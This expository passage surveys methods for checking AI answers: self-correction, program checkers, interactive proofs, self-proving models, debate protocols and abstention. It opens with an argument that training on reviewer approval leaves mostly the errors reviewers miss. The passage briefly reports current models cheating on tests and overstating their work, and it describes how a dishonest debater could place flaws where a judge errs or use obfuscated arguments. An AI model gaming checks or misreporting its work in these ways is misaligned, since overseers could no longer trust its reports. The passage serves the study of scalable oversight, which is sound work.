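Training can also change which errors remain. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan to have AI agents do the research on how to make later AI systems safe. They argue that training on reviewers' approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 100 of 1,000 research reports contain an error, and reviewers catch 90 of them. Training then removes nine tenths of the errors that reviewers can catch and none of the others:

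| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers catch | 90 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10 | 10 |
| All errors | 100 | 19 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 47% |

The reports have improved a great deal, but reviewers miss just as many errors as before. Someone who still assumed the old catch rate of 90% would see that reviewers caught 9 errors and expect them to have missed only one. The number of missed errors could even rise if some of them make a report more convincing and training rewards convincing reports.

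Bowkis and colleagues add that the errors in different reports may be related, because the agents share weights and training data. Ten studies that each have a 10% chance of being wrong are strong evidence together if their errors are independent, but hardly better than one study if they all rest on the same assumption and it has a 10% chance of being false.

They support the argument with examples of current models that cheat on tests or overstate what they have done, but don't measure how the share of overlooked errors changes during training. The argument applies only to tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect training on approval to succeed where reviewers can recognise good work, as with much ordinary writing. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose an overlooked error, but here the error may be in the report that declares a new system safe,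 and people might discover it only after deploying the system.

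## Checking and correcting answers one input at a time

A low average error rate gives little assurance when a decision depends on one answer, such as a report that declares a new system safe. For some concepts, people can still get a guarantee about a particular input from a model that is only right on average. They can work out the answer from the model's answers to other inputs, require evidence that a weaker checker can confirm, have a second model look for mistakes, or let the model refuse to answer.

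### Correcting a program with its own answers

If a concept has a random self-reduction, we can compute the answer on any input from answers on random inputs. We can therefore use a program that is right on most random inputs to get the right answer on every input, no matter which inputs it gets wrong. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this method, called *self-correction*, around 1990, as did Richard Lipton. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* compares it to decoding a damaged message, where the message is the program's table of answers and the damage is its mistakes.

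The simplest case is a linear function of bits. Fix a set S of positions, and let f(x) be 1 if the string x has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise. Write x ⊕ y for the string that has a one wherever exactly one of x and y does. Then f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for all x and y. Now take a program P that computes f but is wrong on 5% of all strings. To find f(x), pick a random string y, ask P about y and about x ⊕ y, and combine the answers. If both are right,

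$$P(y) \oplus P(x \oplus y) \;=\; f(y) \oplus f(x \oplus y) \;=\; f(x).$$

Taken alone, y is a uniformly random string, and so is x ⊕ y. Each answer is therefore wrong with probability 5%, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove the general version, in which a program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs yields the right answer on every input with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Repeating the procedure 21 times with fresh random strings and taking the majority fails only if at least 11 of the repeats are wrong, which has probability at most

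$$\sum_{k=11}^{21} \binom{21}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\; 0.9^{21-k} \;\approx\; 1.4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The procedure works even if P always gets x wrong, because it almost never queries P on x itself. But P must answer each query separately, because a model given both y and x ⊕ y in one conversation could compute x and adjust its answers.

The supervisor also needs evidence that P is right on 95% of inputs. It can get some of this evidence without labels, by picking random x and y and testing whether P(x) ⊕ P(y) equals P(x ⊕ y). O'Donnell and Tan show that if P passes with probability at least 1 − ε, then it agrees with some linear function on all but an ε fraction of inputs. The test doesn't reveal which function this is. A student that has learned the wrong set S can pass it perfectly, and self-correction would then make the student's answers more consistently wrong. A few correct labels are enough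 to tell whether the function is the right one, since two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. A program within 5% of the wrong function errs on at least 45% of inputs, so on 50 random labelled inputs it would typically make 22 or more mistakes, compared with two or three for a program that is right on 95% of inputs.

Linear functions are easy to learn from correct examples, so they don't need this method. The *permanent* of a matrix is a much harder function with the same property. Each way of choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10. Computing the permanent is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

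Lipton's method does all arithmetic modulo a prime p. To find the permanent of M, pick a random matrix X and ask the program about M + X, M + 2X and so on up to M + (n + 1)X, where n is the number of rows. With p = 101 and X having rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), the correct answers are 57, 37 and 51. The permanent of M + kX is a polynomial in k of degree at most n, so n + 1 values determine it, and its value at k = 0 is the permanent of M. For n = 2, that value is

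$$3 \cdot 57 - 3 \cdot 37 + 51 \;=\; 111 \;\equiv\; 10 \pmod{101}.$$

Each matrix given to the program is uniformly random on its own. If the program errs on at most one in 3(n + 1) random matrices, all n + 1 answers are right at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes failure as rare as we like. For n = 100, the program can err on up to about 0.33% of random matrices.

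*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* notes that a self-correctable problem that is intractable in the worst case is also intractable on average. If no efficient program computes the permanent of every matrix, then no efficient program is right on 99.7% of random 100 × 100 matrices and has the corresponding accuracy on n × n matrices for every larger n. Self-correction can therefore help a network give reliable answers only at sizes where the network already does very well on random inputs.

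Satisfiability probably has no self-correction of this kind. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if satisfiability had a random self-reduction that chooses all its questions before seeing any answers. No one knows how to mix a formula with a random one so that the answers for the mixtures determine the answer for the original.

When answers are easy to check, a much less accurate program is enough. For example, the *discrete logarithm* problem is to find the exponent k for which $g^k = x$ in modular arithmetic, given g and x. One can multiply x by $g^B$ for a random B, run the program on the product, subtract B from its output, and check the result by raising g to that power. Even if the program is right on only 1% of inputs, repeating this with a new B each time succeeds after about 100 tries on average.

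### Answers that come with evidence

A satisfying assignment is a certificate that lets the supervisor check a "satisfiable" answer in the same way, no matter how unreliable the model is. It doesn't help the supervisor check "unsatisfiable" answers.

Mathematical proofs can be certificates too, if they are written in a language such as Lean, where a fairly small program checks every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A reader of a Lean-checked manuscript has to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as stated in words. If the manuscript is unchecked, the reader has to follow the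 whole argument or rely on the model's track record. The model's accuracy on the checked manuscripts is a doubtful guide to its accuracy on the others, because the results that are easiest to formalise may also be the ones it is most likely to get right.

Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *program checkers* for answers that come without a certificate. A checker receives a program P and an input x, and may run P on other inputs. If P is correct on every input, the checker must accept its answer on x. If P is wrong on x, the checker must almost always reject the answer.

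Graph isomorphism is a standard example. A graph consists of points and lines between some of them, and two graphs G and H are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. If P answers "isomorphic", the checker uses P to construct the relabelling one point at a time and then tests it. If P answers "not isomorphic", the checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph, and runs P to see whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the coin picked G. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin toss, so P's answer matches it half the time. P would match 20 tosses in a row with a probability of about one in a million.

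The checker can reject a correct answer if P errs on the shuffled copies, so P has to be reliable on that whole family of inputs. Nobody knows whether satisfiability has such a checker.

In an *interactive proof*, the checker, now called the verifier, questions a prover that may lie and may adapt its lies to earlier questions. Every concept in PSPACE has such a proof, including unsatisfiability, whose protocol uses polynomials much like the one for the permanent. The verifier turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others, and the prover claims that the polynomial's values over all assignments add up to 0. In each round, the prover describes how the sum depends on one variable, and the verifier replaces that variable with a random number. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover that lied in one round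 almost always has to lie in the next. After the last round, the verifier catches the remaining lie by evaluating the polynomial at a single point.

The verifier needs only modest computation, but the honest prover has to add up exponentially many values. A bounded learner can't do this for large hard formulas, so the network can't produce the evidence even though it exists.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to act as provers where the honest prover's task is feasible. People write the verifier V by hand and prove that it is sound, meaning that for every input x, every wrong answer y and every prover,

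$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ as the answer to } x] \le s,$$

where s is small. The model itself only has to do well on average. It is β-self-proving if it gives an answer and convinces V of it with probability at least β over inputs from some distribution. At least a share β − s of its answers are then correct.

They tested this on greatest common divisors of pairs of numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, because

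$$(-1) \cdot 84 + 3 \cdot 30 = 6.$$

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor is larger than 6. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters in several ways:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
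| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning that rewards accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for finding such proofs. Models trained on these steps also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example proofs, but it took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. It also needs a model that can already produce some valid proofs, since a model whose proofs all fail gets no reward to learn from.

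The first model in the table is the most accurate, but its users can't tell which 0.2% of its answers are wrong. Users of the last model discard 4% of its answers, most of them correct, but can rely on every answer the verifier accepts. The verifier in effect makes the model an errorless heuristic, so the accepted answers remain reliable even if the inputs change.

Greatest common divisors are easy to compute, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to prove answers about a hard concept. For a hard concept, the trainers might have to choose each proof first and build an example around it, as with planted instances. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may then learn patterns in how the examples were built instead of a general method. Their methods also train a separate model for each kind of question.

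### Debate when correctness depends on human judgement

Nobody can write a sound verifier for the claim that a contract protects a client or that a study has no serious flaws, because these claims depend on human judgement. Theorists treat such judgement as an oracle, which an algorithm can query but not inspect. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that use an arbitrary oracle. They avoid this problem by adding a second model to expose the first model's mistakes.

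In the simplest version of doubly efficient debate, model A writes out all its reasoning step by step, model B names one step that it claims is wrong, and a human judge checks only that step. If the reasoning contains a mistake, an honest B can find it by going through the steps. If it contains none, B gains nothing by objecting. The judge does the same amount of checking for an argument of 100 steps as for one of a million. The honest model needs little more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the work of both the judge and the honest model.

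Human judges often disagree, so another version of the protocol has A state probabilities. In one example, A reviews research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study because it estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in the study. If B objects, human raters look at the study, and A wins if close to 75% of them agree that it is flawed. The number of ratings grows with the square of K, which measures how much the final conclusion changes when the raters' probabilities change slightly. It doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but the constants are large, and for K = 1 the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A version of the theorem that the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants.

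The protocol works only if A can write a complete argument that people could check in full, given enough time. For a satisfiable formula, that argument is the satisfying assignment. For a large unsatisfiable one, it might be a record of an exponentially long search, which no model could write down. This kind of debate saves human effort, but it doesn't make a hard concept easier for the models.

Debate also depends heavily on the judge. If the judge gets 0.1% of steps wrong, an argument of 10,000 steps contains about ten that the judge would get wrong. A dishonest B needs only one of them to defeat a correct argument, and a dishonest A can try to place its flaw in one. Because the debaters choose what the judge sees, average accuracy offers little protection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is always wrong about some questions.

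Writing out every step can be impractical, so in other protocols A splits a claim into a few subclaims, B attacks one, and the process repeats on that subclaim. This allows a trick called the *obfuscated argument*. Suppose A claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. B can use a fast primality test to learn that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which, and will probably attack a true one.

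*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has B estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of finding the false one. A then chooses a subclaim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. The rewards depend on how far B's estimates differ from those in the next round and, in the last round, from human judgement. If A has split the possible factors into ten ranges and neither model knows which range contains a factor, B can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. A will most likely pick a true subclaim, where B's estimate is off by ten percentage points. If A does the same in the next round, B is off by only one percentage point, so A gains very little.

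B's estimates play the same role as the simulator in the regularity lemma. They can be wrong about any particular subclaim, as long as A can't detect a pattern in the errors. B can achieve this with more computation than A, by a factor that grows roughly as $q\,2^{3q}$, where q is the number of subclaims. This expression equals 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so A has to split each claim into very few parts.

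A correct argument must also be *stable*, because B can defeat a fragile one by expressing slight doubt about many subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do is stable with ρ = 4. A claim that fails if any one of its q subclaims fails has ρ = q, and for such claims the protocol saves no work over checking the full argument. If A has no stable argument, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this.

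The guarantee is an average over the training distribution of questions, and it holds only if training reaches an equilibrium where B responds well to whatever A does. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees that A is right on more than 95% of questions if all but about 0.004% of them have stable arguments that A can fully answer. Debate of this kind can therefore supply the low average error rate that the safety case for low-stakes research agents needs, but it doesn't certify the answer to any particular question. Anyone who uses the system on questions from a different distribution still has to rely on the transfer bound.

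Both protocols also assume that the two models are about equally capable, or that B has more computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this assumption and the assumption that one of the models is truthful may both be unrealistic. They show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. The judge can then check a random sample of the judgements the prover reports. If more than 1% of them are false, 300 checks will find at least one false judgement about 95% of the time. The hard part is stopping the prover from changing its answers after it learns which judgements the judge will check, so their protocol makes it commit to checksums of its answers in advance.

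Without robustness or some other structure, a single prover can't work in general, because one false judgement among thousands could decide the outcome. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every single judgement isn't worth much. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people, which helps against careless judges but doesn't make the task robust. Their example is a long legal contract, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention companies and governments that lost millions through a misplaced comma. A random sample of passages would probably miss that comma, but a debater who found it could point it out.

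### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A model can also avoid errors by refusing inputs that its training didn't prepare it for. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study a learner that has labelled examples from a distribution P and must then classify or refuse test inputs that an adversary may have chosen freely. They prove that it can make few errors on the test inputs it classifies while refusing few inputs from P.

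For example, suppose the concept is an interval on a line, "x lies between a and b", with a and b unknown. All training examples lie between 0 and 5, with those above 3 labelled "yes" and the rest "no". The interval could end at 5 or at 60 and fit the labels either way, so the learner can't tell how to classify 50 and should refuse to answer. It can answer "no" for −50, because any interval containing −50 and the "yes" examples would also contain the "no" examples between them.

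For richer concepts, the learner has to see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to refuse. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both seeing them in advance and being able to refuse some. Roughly, there may be many rare kinds of input for which the training labels don't determine the answer. Refusing all of them could mean refusing a large part of P, but the test inputs show which kinds occur. A supervisor therefore has to collect inputs in batches, and can't train a model once and release it with a fixed rule for refusing.

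According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), the share of errors is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules of the allowed kind can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. With d = 100 and a million examples, the bound is about 1%. The bound applies to the test inputs as a whole, so it still doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct.

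However, the learner may refuse many inputs. If it refuses 1% of inputs from P and half of the test inputs are of a kind P never produces, it could refuse about half the test set. An adversary who sends only unfamiliar inputs can make it refuse nearly everything. The method also requires a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on a set of labelled examples, and for many kinds of rules nobody knows an efficient one.

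*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids some of this computation by accepting or rejecting the test distribution as a whole. The learner gets labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled examples from the test distribution. It either certifies that its classifier has a low error rate on the test distribution or declines to use the classifier there. It must accept when the two distributions are the same, so it cannot decline every time. The paper gives provably efficient algorithms for some kinds of concept and shows that the guaranteed error rates are the best possible up to constant factors.

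Tests of this kind typically compare averages, such as how often two features occur together in each set of examples. With 1,000 features, there are about 500,000 averages involving at most two features and about 42 billion involving at most four, so more thorough tests quickly require far more computation. Tests that use only a few features at a time can miss a decisive change. Suppose the training inputs are random 1,000-bit strings, and the test inputs are random 1,000-bit strings with an even number of ones. Any 999 bits of a test input still look like independent coin tosses, so comparing a few bits at a time reveals no difference. Yet the concept "x has an even number of ones" is true of half the training inputs and all the test inputs. A test is therefore reliable only for the kinds of concept that someone has analysed it for.

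The basic guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that one of the rules the learner considers is exactly right, but if P ≠ NP, no efficient rule is right about satisfiability at every input size. All the efficient rules that fit the training labels might therefore agree on a formula and be wrong. Formulas from the hard core also occur in the training distribution, so a learner that refuses only unfamiliar inputs would not refuse them.
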